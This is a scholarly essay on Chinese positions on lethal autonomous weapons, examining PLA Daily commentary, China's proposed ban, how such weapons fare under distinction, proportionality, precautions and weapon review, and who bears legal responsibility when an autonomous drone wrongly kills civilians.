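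Critics have complained for years that such a ban would cover almost nothing. China had already listed the same traits in April 2018, and Kania objected that they left out the weapons most armed forces, including the PLA, were developing. No military seemed to want a weapon it couldn't stop. Indiscriminate weapons would break the rule of distinction anyway, and if a weapon kept learning in battle, the enemy could manipulate what it learned. Mako adds that China's contributions through 2025 kept the requirement that a weapon have all five traits. In his view, this requirement suits human supervision on the loop much better than human approval of each attack.

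China's reply starts from the "killing chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack. China argues that autonomy outside this chain raises no humanitarian concern, however autonomous the system is, and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. It adds that autonomy at some links of the chain doesn't necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general ban would therefore undermine legitimate defence.

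The argument about reconnaissance drones doesn't answer the criticism, because the critics worry about machines that choose whom to attack. The example also fits poorly with the paper's own account, which two paragraphs later lists observation as the first link of the killing chain. A reconnaissance drone that reports a wedding party as fighters can get people killed even if an officer approves the strike.

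The point about individual links is much better. A missile that steers itself to a target chosen by a person may well endanger fewer civilians than an unguided shell, which is a good reason not to ban all autonomy in weapons. But it doesn't justify banning only weapons with all five traits, since China could oppose a general ban and still prohibit any weapon that was both lethal and impossible to stop. Much therefore depends on how strictly states would regulate the acceptable weapons, and the paper lets each country choose its own measures according to its national situation.

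### An English clause missing from the Chinese

Xinhua's English report on Jiang Bin's 11 March 2026 statement opened with the pledge to keep all relevant weapon systems under human control. A repost of the ministry's WeChat text includes both the Chinese and English versions, and this clause appears only in the English.

In Chinese, Jiang said that military applications of AI should remain "led by people" (应坚持由人主导), and immediately went on to oppose the pursuit of military hegemony. The English version says "human primacy must be upheld" at that point, then adds the clause about weapon systems. The two commitments differ in scope. An army whose generals used AI only as an adviser could say its AI was "led by people" even if some of its drones picked their own targets. Those drones would conflict with the English clause, at least if the ministry considered them "relevant", a word it leaves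 undefined.

One clause is weak evidence that the ministry promises foreigners more than it tells its own people, though this would fit Ellis's view that China tailors its statements on autonomous weapons to the audience. The Chinese text does condemn letting algorithms hold the power of life and death over people. The 2022 paper's requirement that acceptable weapons always remain under human control is also available in Chinese, and the CISS drafters reproduce it. A translator may have added a familiar line from China's diplomacy. Whatever the reason, the clause shouldn't be quoted as something the ministry said in Chinese that day.

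### The right to fire

In their March 2021 *PLA Daily* column on unmanned war, Liang and Hong disagreed about how much of the fighting people should do. According to Metcalf's summary, Liang argued that people have always tried to improve their means of fighting and that intelligent weapons are the next step. Liang also argued that wars would kill very few people once unmanned systems did nearly all the fighting.

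Hong replied that people would remain involved throughout, from designing the systems to starting the war and commanding the operations. More intelligent weapons would require more high-level commanders, and people had to control the fighting even though it might be unmanned. Hong also argued that fighting from a distance makes it easier to decide to go to war and weakens moral restraint in battle, so people must keep the "right to fire" to ensure that the weapons operate as humans intend.

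The two views, as Metcalf reports them, are less opposed than they look, although he calls them nearly polar opposites and infers that the PLA was still undecided. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board, so a drone is unmanned even when a pilot a thousand kilometres away holds the right to fire. Liang could accept everything Hong said about firing and still expect machines to do nearly all the fighting.

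Hong's main example, the civilians killed by American drones, also works against the conclusion, because human crews operated those drones and had the right to fire. If distance weakens restraint, as Hong believes, leaving the trigger with a distant human does not restore it. The American definition of meaningful human control comes closer to addressing what went wrong, because it requires adequate information.

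Hong's position may also be hard to maintain under pressure. Zhu and colleagues warn that great powers may give machines more of the right to fire (开火权) to keep their military advantage as battle becomes too fast for humans to react, and they don't exempt China from this warning.

### Counting the reassurances

Many other articles in the newspaper take Hong's side. Lim used Chinese keywords for AI, command and Party control to select the roughly 57,000 articles he searched from a collection of more than 145,000, published from January 2018 to June 2026. He then searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's final authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the last decision, or responsibility for it, with wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". There were 45 such articles in 2018 and 153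 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513.

Between 2018 and 2025, the number of articles containing the reassurance about the commander's authority grew 3.4-fold, while the number of AI articles grew 2.6-fold. The share of AI articles containing the reassurance therefore rose from about 4.7 percent to about 6.1 percent. Had the share stayed at its 2018 level, the growth in AI coverage would still have produced about 117 such articles in 2025. Roughly two-thirds of the increase thus comes from the newspaper writing more about AI, and only a third from its writers mentioning the commander's authority more often in AI articles. Articles linking AI to command, a narrower group, roughly tripled, so the share among them can't have risen by much. Lim's figures support his claim that enthusiasm for AI hasn't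 crowded out the reassurance, but they are weaker evidence that the PLA has become more insistent about it.

Lim didn't have the articles classified by hand, and he cautions that the counts show how often the paper uses a certain framing and don't replace a close reading of each article. A search for "human-in-the-loop" could pick up a description of American policy, or a prediction that the loop will soon be too fast for humans. The Liang and Hong column might well count as one affirmation, though half of it supports the opposite view. The search would miss an article that made the same case in unusual words.

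The method also treats different kinds of control alike. A general who chooses the plan, sets the limits and can cancel the operation has the final decision in the sense that *PLA Daily* usually defends. But if the drones carrying out the plan choose their own targets, no person has approved any of the individual attacks. An article could affirm the general's authority, and add one to Lim's count, even if its writer had no view on whether drones should be allowed to choose targets.

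## Whether intelligent weapons can obey the law of war

Chinese lawyers who write about autonomous weapons generally accept that the law of war already covers them, but are less sure that a machine could ever meet its requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Li Qiang and Xie Dan make the pessimistic case in *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law* (2019). By "AI weapons" they mean autonomous weapons. They wrote the article in English for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, and called it a Chinese perspective.

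Strictly speaking, a machine cannot obey or break the law. Li and Xie agree that the legal duties fall on people, because people design, program and use these weapons. A weapon could still "comply" either by making the legal judgment itself in the field or by carrying out a judgment that people made before launch. Much of the disagreement arises because writers have different meanings in mind.

Many existing autonomous weapons are easier to use lawfully. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. A commander who fires an anti-radar missile over open sea can make nearly all the legal judgments before launch. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and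 against what targets. When the target is infantry in a town, a judgment made an hour earlier may be of little use.

### Distinction

Li and Xie object that an AI weapon can hardly tell whether a person is willing to fight. A better camera would show a rifle more clearly, but not whether the man holding it is a soldier or a farmer guarding his sheep, and the law treats the two differently.

In 2021 Zhang and Yang, the National University of Defense Technology scientists, listed "algorithmic differentiation" (Metcalf's translation) among the basic ethical dilemmas of lethal autonomous weapons. "Differentiation" is probably 区分, Chinese lawyers' term for distinction, as in the principle of distinction (区分原则). If so, their ethical dilemma is the same as the legal one. The law distinguishes people by their status and by what they are doing, but software has to rely on what its sensors can measure,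 such as shape, heat and movement. *人工智能应用于军事的伦理问题* ("Ethical problems of applying AI to the military"), a 2024 survey by He Jie and colleagues, civilians at Dalian Medical University, puts identification technology and moral judgment under a single heading.

On the other side, China's 2022 working paper assumes that a highly autonomous weapon can comply with all three rules as long as people keep control of it. Pan Kun, a doctoral student at the Beijing Institute of Technology's law school, argues this side in more legal terms in *致命性自主武器的国际法规制研究* ("Regulating lethal autonomous weapons through international law"). Pan classes these weapons as military equipment and considers a total ban impractical and the case for it insufficiently reasoned.

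Neither position requires a machine to do better than a soldier, a bolder claim that is easier to find in the West. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, has argued that robots might behave better than people in battle because they feel no fear or anger and needn't shoot first to protect themselves. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Liang's prediction of unmanned wars with very few deaths, but replacing soldiers with machines could spare the soldiers and still kill many civilians.

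A weapon that makes mistakes is not necessarily unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a non-Chinese work, argues that critics misunderstand the principle, which forbids making civilians the object of an attack and forbids indiscriminate attacks. A soldier who reasonably mistakes a civilian for a fighter violates neither prohibition. Reliability still matters, because Additional Protocol I treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A drone that hit lorries more or less at random would be such a weapon, but one that occasionally misidentified a lorry might not be.

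Even if Li and Xie are right about what machines fail to understand, that would not by itself show that autonomous weapons violate the principle of distinction. An anti-ship missile does not have to determine whether the crew is willing to fight. The objection is much stronger against a weapon that targets individual people when no human is in a position to judge what those people are doing.

### Proportionality

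Li and Xie don't expect AI weapons to respect proportionality. They reason that a machine has no human feelings and cannot understand the historical, cultural or religious value of an object. The point about culture is not very convincing, since an army could load a list of protected shrines and museums into the software. Military advantage looks harder to program because it depends on the commander's plan, which may have changed since launch. A drone might count the people in a courtyard quite accurately and still be unable to assess how much it matters to destroy the gun beside them.

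This is presumably the "dilemma of military needs and collateral damage" that Zhang and Yang recognise. The usual answer is that the commander does the weighing, by deciding in advance how much civilian harm a type of target would justify. The software only compares its estimate of the harm with that limit.

This may work well for one strike in the next few minutes, but it becomes more doubtful as the number of weapons grows. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design III* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes Atlas, a swarm system that the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation demonstrated in March 2026. One operator directed up to 96 drones, which the developers claimed could tell targets apart, divide up the tasks and strike on their own. If the operator allowed each drone one expected civilian death and all 96 struck at that limit, the expected toll would be 96 civilians, even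 though every drone had stayed within its ceiling. Someone would still have to judge whether the whole operation was worth that toll. The operator could instead set one ceiling for the whole swarm, but the drones would then have to keep a shared count over radio links that the enemy might jam.

### Precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the main duty of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack. Li and Xie apply it to programmers as well as end users, because a programmer's choices may determine which vehicles a drone recognises. This reading stretches the text, since an engineer who wrote the recognition software four years before the war did not obviously plan or decide on any particular attack. This may be part of why Li and Xie also want new rules on design.

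Machines can probably help most with precautions. Unlike an artillery shell, a drone can circle for ten minutes, look at the target from several sides and break off at the last second, without risking a pilot's life. Since the law requires *feasible* precautions, an army that owns such drones may have to do more checking than one that doesn't.

Intelligent weapons have difficulty noticing what nobody expected. A drone told to break off an attack if it sees civilians may not recognise a family under a tarpaulin in the back of a lorry. In an earlier article, Mako warned that weapons outside China's proposed ban could still fail to distinguish civilians, assess proportionality or take precautions, especially when cluttered surroundings make their behaviour unpredictable.

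Zhang and Yang preferred a combination of people and machines, which they called the "current optimal weapon system". In such a system, the software could follow the vehicle and estimate the blast, while a person judged intentions and military advantage. The word "current" leaves them free to change their minds if the software improves. Li and Xie's objection is less likely to change, because they doubt that a machine could ever understand what a life is worth.

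### A soldier who stops fighting

Soldiers are lawful targets, but the law protects them once they clearly express an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. A soldier's status can therefore change in a second while the uniform stays the same.

A drone might carry an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, with only two labels for people, "combatant" and "civilian". If a soldier in a trench drops his rifle and raises his hands, the classifier labels him a combatant both before and after. Both labels are in a sense right, but shooting him is lawful only before he surrenders. The designers could add a third label and train the program on pictures of raised hands and white flags, but that wouldn't help much with a soldier lying face down and motionless. The law allows the drone to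 attack him if he is asleep but not if he is unconscious from a wound, and the two cases might look identical from sixty metres up.

The law protects people whom the attacker recognises as out of the fight, and also those whom the attacker should have recognised as such in the circumstances. A commander who attacked infantry with a drone that could not detect surrender would probably have trouble using that limitation as a defence.

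This problem has reached the Chinese popular press. In July 2025 the Fujian newspaper *Haixia Dushi Bao* (2025), in *史上首次，人类士兵向机器人部队投降* ("For the first time in history, human soldiers surrender to a robot force"), covered Ukraine's claim that its robots had captured Russian soldiers. The writer asked whether an armed robot without feelings or empathy could tell doctors, the wounded and civilians apart, and noted that Russia's Uran-9 combat robot leaves the decision to fire with its operator, although the technology would allow the robot to decide. If people were watching through the Ukrainian robots' cameras, the episode shows only that a soldier can surrender to a distant operator. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a more troubling but unconfirmed claim that drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a Ukrainian test around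 mid-2024. If the claim is true, a soldier who tried to surrender to one of those drones would have depended on its software to recognise the attempt.

Arkin's argument is somewhat persuasive here. Frightened or vengeful soldiers sometimes shoot people who are surrendering, and an army can afford to lose a cheap drone that holds fire until the target is clear. But the drone will hold fire only if its designers have programmed it to do so when the target is uncertain, and if its commanders accept that some real enemies will get away.

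Zhang and Yang would have a human operator check the camera image. That should save the man with his hands up, as long as the video link works and the operator has time to look. It is less likely to protect the motionless soldier, because the operator has the same ambiguous image as the software. The case gives Li and Xie good grounds for keeping autonomous weapons away from infantry, but it doesn't show that a person would always decide correctly.

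### Weapon review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty also applies in peacetime. The reference to circumstances is important for autonomous weapons because a reviewer could approve a drone for use against warships but forbid its use over a city.

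Li and Xie divide the review into four questions:

1. Does a specific treaty, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, forbid the weapon?
2. Would it cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
3. Is it likely to have indiscriminate effects?
4. Is it compatible with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience?

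A drone with an ordinary explosive warhead would pass the first two questions about as easily as an artillery shell. Its software hardly matters until the reviewer asks about indiscriminate effects. The answer to that question depends almost entirely on where the army plans to use the drone and how it behaves there. To judge this, the reviewer needs test results, preferably from places that resemble the intended battlefield, because technical drawings and the text of the Geneva Conventions aren't enough.

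China has been a party to the protocol since 1983. Article 70 of its National Defense Law affirms the duty to observe treaties, and in a 2021 position paper, which Metcalf quotes, the foreign ministry asks countries to ensure that new weapons comply with humanitarian law. China has said much less about its own reviews and, according to Mako, does not publish detailed procedures comparable to those of many Western states.

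That silence is not unusual. In its commentary on the protocols, the ICRC reads Article 36 as implying a duty to set up internal procedures, and says that other parties can ask to be informed about them. The ICRC also acknowledges that only a limited number of states are known to have such procedures. Mako nevertheless concludes that China often subordinates legal considerations to military priorities. He points out that records of a drone's decisions, software that monitors it in action, and independent legal reviews are hard to find in Chinese programmes. This is good evidence that outsiders cannot check what the PLA does, but much weaker evidence that nobody inside checks, since an army that treats weapon plans as state secrets would hide its reviews whether they were strict or lax.

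Weapons that keep learning are a problem for any system of review, because a verdict applies only to the weapon as tested. Suppose reviewers approve a drone that recognises armoured vehicles, and the drone then learns in combat that vehicles moving in convoy are usually military. If it encounters a convoy of ambulances, it will apply a rule that did not exist at the time of the review. No engineer changed the drone, so nothing prompted a new review.

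An army could prevent this by freezing the software before each mission and treating every retrained version as a new weapon, or at least as a modification that needs testing, but its weapons would then adapt more slowly. If the enemy repaints its vehicles on Monday and a drone's updated software isn't approved until Friday, the drone will fail to recognize many of them in the meantime. China's proposed ban would cover a learning weapon only if it also had the other four traits, so any other learning weapon would be left to national review.

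Even software that never changes is difficult to review. Liao Kuei-ying (2022), in *論國際法之新武器法律審查制度* ("On the legal review of new weapons in international law"), writes that effective standards for reviewing and testing autonomous weapons are lacking. Liao is a military judge in Taiwan, so the article is evidence about the legal problem but not about the PLA. Liao suggests adopting the American practice of reviewing such weapons in two stages, and having lawyers and engineers work together during development. Li and Xie also want states to give designers legal advisers. A lawyer who first sees a weapon when it is finished can forbid it or restrict its use, but may be too late to change what the software was built to recognise.

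### The Martens clause

Li and Xie's last review question comes from the Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The modern version, in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On a narrow reading, it means only that something the treaties don't forbid isn't automatically allowed. On a broad reading, a weapon could be unlawful because it offends humanity or the public conscience, even if it broke no other rule. By giving the clause its own place in a weapon review, Li and Xie seem to adopt something close to the broad reading.

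They list public conscience as a legal test but then make little use of it. They argue that states must completely prohibit highly lethal AI weapons with a high level of autonomy, though non-lethal ones might be permissible. Their reason is that a machine can hardly understand the right to life, because it can be repaired and reprogrammed repeatedly, while a person lives only once. They concede that this may not persuade, because it is an ethical argument and not a legal one, but they could have presented the ban as an application of the public conscience test.

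The concession was probably wise, because Li and Xie would have needed evidence of what the public thinks to show what the public conscience dictates, and they give none. Their argument would also apply to torpedoes, which don't understand the right to life either, and few people think torpedoes are unlawful for that reason. Li and Xie would need to explain why a weapon's lack of understanding matters more once it chooses the target. One answer might be that someone who aims a torpedo at a ship has at least considered the people on board. *论自主武器的人道主义规制* (2024) ("On the humanitarian regulation of autonomous weapons"), a Chinese journal article, finds a basis for a similar answer in Kant's ideas of moral responsibility and human dignity, which it uses to defend meaningful human control.

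A real case from *Army of None*, by the American analyst and former soldier Paul Scharre, shows what the clause might add. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, both from the National University of Defense Technology, reviewed the book in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will transform future war", 2019). They identify its central question as whether to give machines the power to decide over life and death, and recommend it as a useful reference while noting the limits of Scharre's position. Scharre recalls a girl of five or six who scouted his team's position for Taliban fighters in Afghanistan. He believed that the law allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. A robot that followed the targeting rules exactly might have fired. Anyone who thinks that would have been wrong must want the robot to do more than comply with the rule of distinction, and the obvious legal basis for requiring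 more is the principles of humanity.

### Humanoid robots

In July 2025 *PLA Daily* published an article on humanoid combat robots by Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang, without giving their affiliations. Dang summarises it in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*. The three warned that routine, large-scale use of such robots could lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", and that legal charges and moral condemnation would inevitably follow. They wanted the military to do ethical and legal research on the robots. They also said that armed humanoids clearly violate Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being.

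Asimov's law is little help here because it forbids all harm to people, so every lethal weapon would break it, while the law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants. The paper's other phrase combines indiscriminate attacks with accidental deaths, which the law treats separately. A robot that sprayed a street with bullets would be attacking indiscriminately. But if a robot shot a plumber because his wrench looked like a pistol, the death might be accidental and the attack not indiscriminate, provided that the robot's users had tested it properly and had good reason to trust it.

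A humanoid robot would raise the same legal questions as a tracked vehicle running the same software, but its shape affects where it can go. A machine that climbs stairs and opens doors is useful for fighting inside buildings, where civilians hide and soldiers surrender at a distance of three metres. Some of these people may also expect a robot with a face and hands to understand a gesture.

The article doesn't seem to have been a call for a ban. *China Warns of Rogue Robot Troops Unleashing Terminator-Style "Indiscriminate Killings"* (2025), an English account of it reposted on a blog, quotes its call for robots that can "suspend and limit excessive use of force", evidently on the assumption that engineers could build this in. Li and Xie would presumably reject an armed humanoid that chose its own targets but accept one that carried stretchers. Under Zhang and Yang's approach, a person would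 have to keep control of the decision to shoot. Pan would send the robot to a weapon review, which might approve it for removing mines but not for clearing fighters from flats.

*PLA Daily* has also published a commentary praising these robots' combat advantages. It credited them with combining "tactical flexibility and strategic deterrence", according to OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into 'intelligent warfare'*. TechSpot's *Humanoid robots are being prepared for combat* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that China is moving the robots from laboratories to military training grounds. The legal questions are hardest in urban combat, which is the focus of this work according to OECD's *China Accelerates Development of AI-Powered Humanoid Military Robots* (2026), a machine-written summary.

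### New treaty or existing law

Li and Xie insist that existing law applies without exception, but they want a new convention because they think existing law doesn't fully answer the problems of design. The convention would at least set design standards and hold states responsible for how they design and program highly autonomous weapons, and for making or transferring such weapons in breach of international law. Their models include the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, neither of which China has joined.

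Pan would rely mainly on existing law, with better reviews when a state adds AI to a lawful weapon. He would also forbid states to put AI into weapons that are already unlawful, but this adds little, since a nerve-gas shell is illegal with or without a guidance chip. He would limit new treaties to particular subjects. One would restore a balance among nuclear powers as they add AI to their arsenals, and another would keep fully autonomous AI out of the supreme command of armed forces. Neither would cover a drone that shoots a wounded soldier, so for that case Pan relies entirely on the quality of a review that outsiders cannot see.

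The 2024 article on humanitarian regulation falls between these positions. It finds that meaningful human control is less effective as a concept because its elements are unclear and it has no clear route into law. It proposes settling the concept's legal status under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and regulating weapons by grade and type, using distinctions drawn by the British roboticist Noel Sharkey. Different requirements could then apply to a ship's missile-defence gun and a drone that hunts people.

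Countries may reinterpret the existing rules whether or not they negotiate a treaty. Li and Xie expect the gap in AI technology between countries to lead to different readings. A country that owns autonomous weapons has an interest in reading "feasible" precautions as requiring little, while a country that can only be their target has good reason to demand more.

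## Who answers for harm done by an intelligent weapon

Accountability means that someone has to explain a harm and face the consequences, and it takes several legal forms. Under criminal law, people are guilty only if they did something the law forbids, usually on purpose but sometimes through carelessness. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. State responsibility requires a country that breaks international law to make reparation, but it doesn't send anyone to prison. Manufacturer liability requires the maker of a defective product to pay for the damage it causes, sometimes even if the maker was careful.

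In a hypothetical case, an army sends an autonomous drone to hunt rocket launchers on the edge of a town. The enemy has just brought in a new type of launcher, so engineers have had only four days to retrain the drone's classifier. The field unit that supplied the training pictures was also in a hurry. It labelled some box-bodied lorries as launchers, included almost no ambulances, and reported that it had checked everything. The drone mistakes an ambulance for a launcher and destroys it without human approval, killing two medics and a patient.

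The details are plausible. Lim found *PLA Daily* articles warning that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets, and disciplinary regulations that the CMC issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". Lim thinks that false reporting is much less of a danger to targeting software than to planning software, because targeting software learns mostly from sensor data. However, people still have to label the images, and they could label them falsely.

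### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists if a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held to answer for it. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known form in 2007. Applied to the ambulance, it runs roughly like this:

1. No person chose to attack the ambulance.
2. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
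3. Nobody had enough control or foresight, because the software was opaque and the battlefield unpredictable.
4. The drone cannot answer for the deaths either.
5. So nobody can fairly be made to answer for them.

Critics of autonomous weapons add that an army shouldn't use a weapon if nobody answers for its mistakes. Chinese authors know the argument well. Zhang and Yang, in Metcalf's translation, blame the gap on the "dehumanization of lethal decision-making". He Jie and colleagues, the Dalian Medical University researchers, list the attribution of responsibility among the main ethical problems of military AI. They recommend steadily reducing the "accountability gap" along with technical flaws, so they seem to regard it as a fault that can be repaired and not as grounds for a ban. (They list a CMC military theory project among their sources of funding.)

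Li and Xie dispute the idea that the machine made the choice. They argue that because the legal duties fall on people, nobody may use a machine's "error" as an excuse. This is right, but it doesn't answer the gap argument, which is that none of the people involved chose that particular target. Li and Xie show that the culprit, if there is one, must be human, but the engineer, the unit and the commander can still blame one another.

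Li and Xie have a better reply on the control requirement. They argue that if a weapon is fully autonomous, the people who decide to use it, normally senior commanders and civilian officials, bear individual criminal responsibility for any serious violations. Their reasoning is presumably that anyone who releases a machine they cannot control has chosen to run the risk. That is persuasive if a test report had warned the commander about box-bodied vehicles, but less so if the drone had passed every test.

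Li and Xie also report that many Chinese researchers place the primary responsibility on end users, and trace this view to Article 35(1) of Additional Protocol I, which limits warring parties' right to choose their weapons. Article 35(1) is a poor basis for this view because it addresses the warring parties and doesn't cover how to divide blame between a programmer and an operator.

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei wrote in *PLA Daily* in May 2020 that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when the data is poisoned, and that several AI systems on one battlefield can interfere with each other and make accidents more likely. Wang Yingming and Shi Chao, ethicists at the China University of Petroleum's school of Marxism, go further in *Ethical considerations and global governance over offensive AI* (2025). They argue that the "black box" of machine decisions blurs responsibility, and that after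 a wrong decision nobody can actually and fairly bear the moral responsibility for a disaster.

Their conclusion is harder to accept because they define "offensive AI" as AI that people misuse to gather information and carry out malicious orders. If somebody has misused a machine, that person can already be blamed. The conclusion fits an honest mistake like the ambulance strike better than it fits offensive AI as they define it.

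The opacity premise also has a weakness that none of these authors exploits. An engineer who trains a classifier on almost no ambulances can predict that it will sometimes misidentify them, even if nobody could have predicted that the drone would hit this ambulance on this road. Blaming someone for carelessness usually requires only that they could foresee that kind of harm. Marta Bo, a non-Chinese critic writing in the online edition of the *Harvard National Security Journal*, likewise disputes the idea that mistakes in war, with or without AI, must always leave gaps in accountability.

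Hardly anyone in the Chinese debate wants to hold the weapon itself responsible. Li and Xie refuse to class AI weapons as combatants who could bear legal responsibility. Wang and Shi quote another Chinese scholar's argument that punishing robots is meaningless because they feel neither pain nor pleasure. Wang and Shi place offensive AI somewhere between a pure tool and a moral agent, and want engineers to give it something like moral reasoning, but they insist on human "moral sovereignty" over machines.

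### Only a commander can bear it

Lim found that *PLA Daily* usually argues that only a human commander can bear the responsibility of war. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), a *PLA Daily* article of 31 December 2024 made a similar case, describing AI as unable to reflect on its actions or take responsibility for its decisions. The article favoured a division of labour in which "humans plan and AI executes", with commanders making the final decisions as a safeguard against black-box errors.

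The claim that only people can bear responsibility is a premise of the responsibility gap argument, so it doesn't refute it. If the claim is true, either a person answers for the ambulance or nobody does. *PLA Daily*'s writers still need to show that the commander had enough control for the blame to be fair. The 2024 article would meet that requirement if commanders made the final decision on each attack. However, Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most Chinese writers expected people to keep command at the strategic level but have only limited control of machines at the tactical level, where the drone operates.

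Requiring human approval wouldn't necessarily help. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved AI-generated targets in an average of 20 seconds. It's easy to identify an officer who approved a target with only 20 seconds and a blurred picture of a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the officer deserves the blame.

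The *PLA Daily* position makes more sense as a rule about the commander's job. Navies often relieve a captain whose ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep and a junior officer was steering. Captains know beforehand that they will have to answer for such accidents, so they have a strong reason to train their crews. A PLA commander could accept drones on the same terms and lose the command if one of them hit an ambulance. That would give the commander a reason to ask about the training data. The rule would not justify a prison sentence, because most people would want to see some personal fault before imprisoning a commander.

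### Responsibility shared five ways

Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu, writing in PLA Daily (2020), were less confident about finding one responsible person. They called assigning responsibility perhaps the most criticised ethical issue in intelligentized warfare. In a traditional war, they argued, an investigator can trace harm to whoever operated the weapon. But an intelligent weapon can to some extent identify and judge for itself, and it may "short-circuit" because of a design oversight, a program defect or an operating mistake. In their view, designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors must then share responsibility.

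Wu and Qiao argue that this makes it much harder to work out afterwards who was responsible for what, and that people stop feeling responsible. For the second point they rely on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who observed that when a task is divided into many small jobs, each job seems harmless to the person doing it. The soldier who labelled the lorries can see the work as just sorting pictures, and the engineer can see it as just meeting a deadline.

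These problems need different remedies. People may feel less guilty when they share the blame, but each can still be fully responsible, as when five people push a piano out of a window and it hits a pedestrian. The ambulance is a harder case because the five groups had no common plan and may never have met. Mako suggests allocating responsibility in advance among programmers, manufacturers and commanders according to the risks each of them handles, much as product liability law does. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an article from the US Naval Academy, proposes a form of collective responsibility for failures with "many hands". Either idea would address Wu and Qiao's first worry, but the soldier with the pictures wouldn't feel any worse unless the soldier knew that they would bear part of the blame.

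Wu and Qiao's main evidence is weaker than their analysis. They write that nearly a third of those killed by American drone strikes abroad in recent years were civilians, and that nobody took responsibility for their deaths. But people were flying those drones, as in Hong's example. If nobody answered for the deaths, the more likely reasons are that the strikes were thought lawful or that the authorities didn't want to prosecute. A government with that attitude would leave the ambulance crew's families without justice even if a human pilot had fired the missile.

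Still, they argue that a war cannot be called just if nobody is ultimately responsible for it, an unusually strong conclusion for *PLA Daily*. They don't limit this to American wars. Jiang Bin made a milder argument in his March 2026 statement, saying that unrestricted military AI erodes the constraints of ethics and responsibility in war.

### The law inside China

If the drone belonged to the PLA, a criminal case would probably start with the chapter of China's Criminal Law on servicemen's breaches of duty, Articles 420 to 451. Article 446 punishes servicemen who cruelly injure (残害) innocent residents or plunder their property in an area of military operations during wartime. The penalty is up to five years in prison in ordinary cases and can be death in the worst. Under Article 451, wartime can begin without a declaration of war, when a unit receives a combat mission.

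The article fits massacres much better than software errors. 残害 suggests deliberate cruelty, and a court would have to read it very broadly to apply it to a commander who believed the drone was attacking a launcher. "Residents" may also exclude a wounded enemy soldier in the ambulance.

Article 436 looks more promising. It covers servicemen who, in serious circumstances, break the rules on using weapons and equipment and cause an accident that kills or badly injures someone. It doesn't require a wish to harm, and the maximum sentence is seven years. Article 425 punishes commanders and personnel on duty whose neglect has serious consequences, with at least five years if the offence happens in wartime. Both articles require that somebody broke a rule or neglected a duty, and the PLA hasn't published any rules on retraining a classifier before a mission.

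A civilian engineer would probably fall outside this chapter unless carrying out a military task. Article 370, in the chapter on crimes against national defence interests, applies to people who supply substandard weapons to the armed forces, either knowingly or through negligence with serious consequences. A classifier that had passed its acceptance tests would be hard to call substandard, even if the tests included no ambulances. Under Article 16, harm is not a crime if it resulted from causes that a person could not resist or foresee, rather than from intent or negligence. A Chinese court might therefore acquit the defendant, leaving a responsibility gap.

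Li and Xie, Wu and Qiao, and Wang and Shi argue from ethics or international law and don't apply any of these articles to autonomous weapons. Specialists in Chinese criminal law may have done so elsewhere.

PLA members accused of such crimes go before military courts, so the army would investigate and judge its own people, using evidence about its own secret software. No international court is likely to try the case. In 1998 China voted against the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, and it has never joined. The court could still try a Chinese officer for a war crime committed on a member state's territory, if someone handed the officer over. But China's absence matters less here than it would after a deliberate attack, because the relevant war crime under the statute is *intentionally* directing an attack at medical transport.

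Command responsibility doesn't close this gap in accountability, because the doctrine covers crimes by subordinates and a drone is not a subordinate who can commit one. Mako points out that the doctrine also requires effective control, but thinks it could still apply to commanders who deploy a system with foreseeable and serious targeting defects. Li and Xie's approach is simpler because it holds commanders responsible for their own decision to use the drone.

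State responsibility is easier to establish than criminal guilt, though Mako doubts that lawyers can readily attribute a machine's unpredictable acts to a state. That doubt seems overstated when soldiers launched the machine. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable for compensation where a violation calls for it. Proving a violation is harder, because a reasonable mistake about a target may not be one. The injured country would have a better case if it argued that the attacker failed to take feasible precautions when it used the classifier so close to a town after retraining it in four days.

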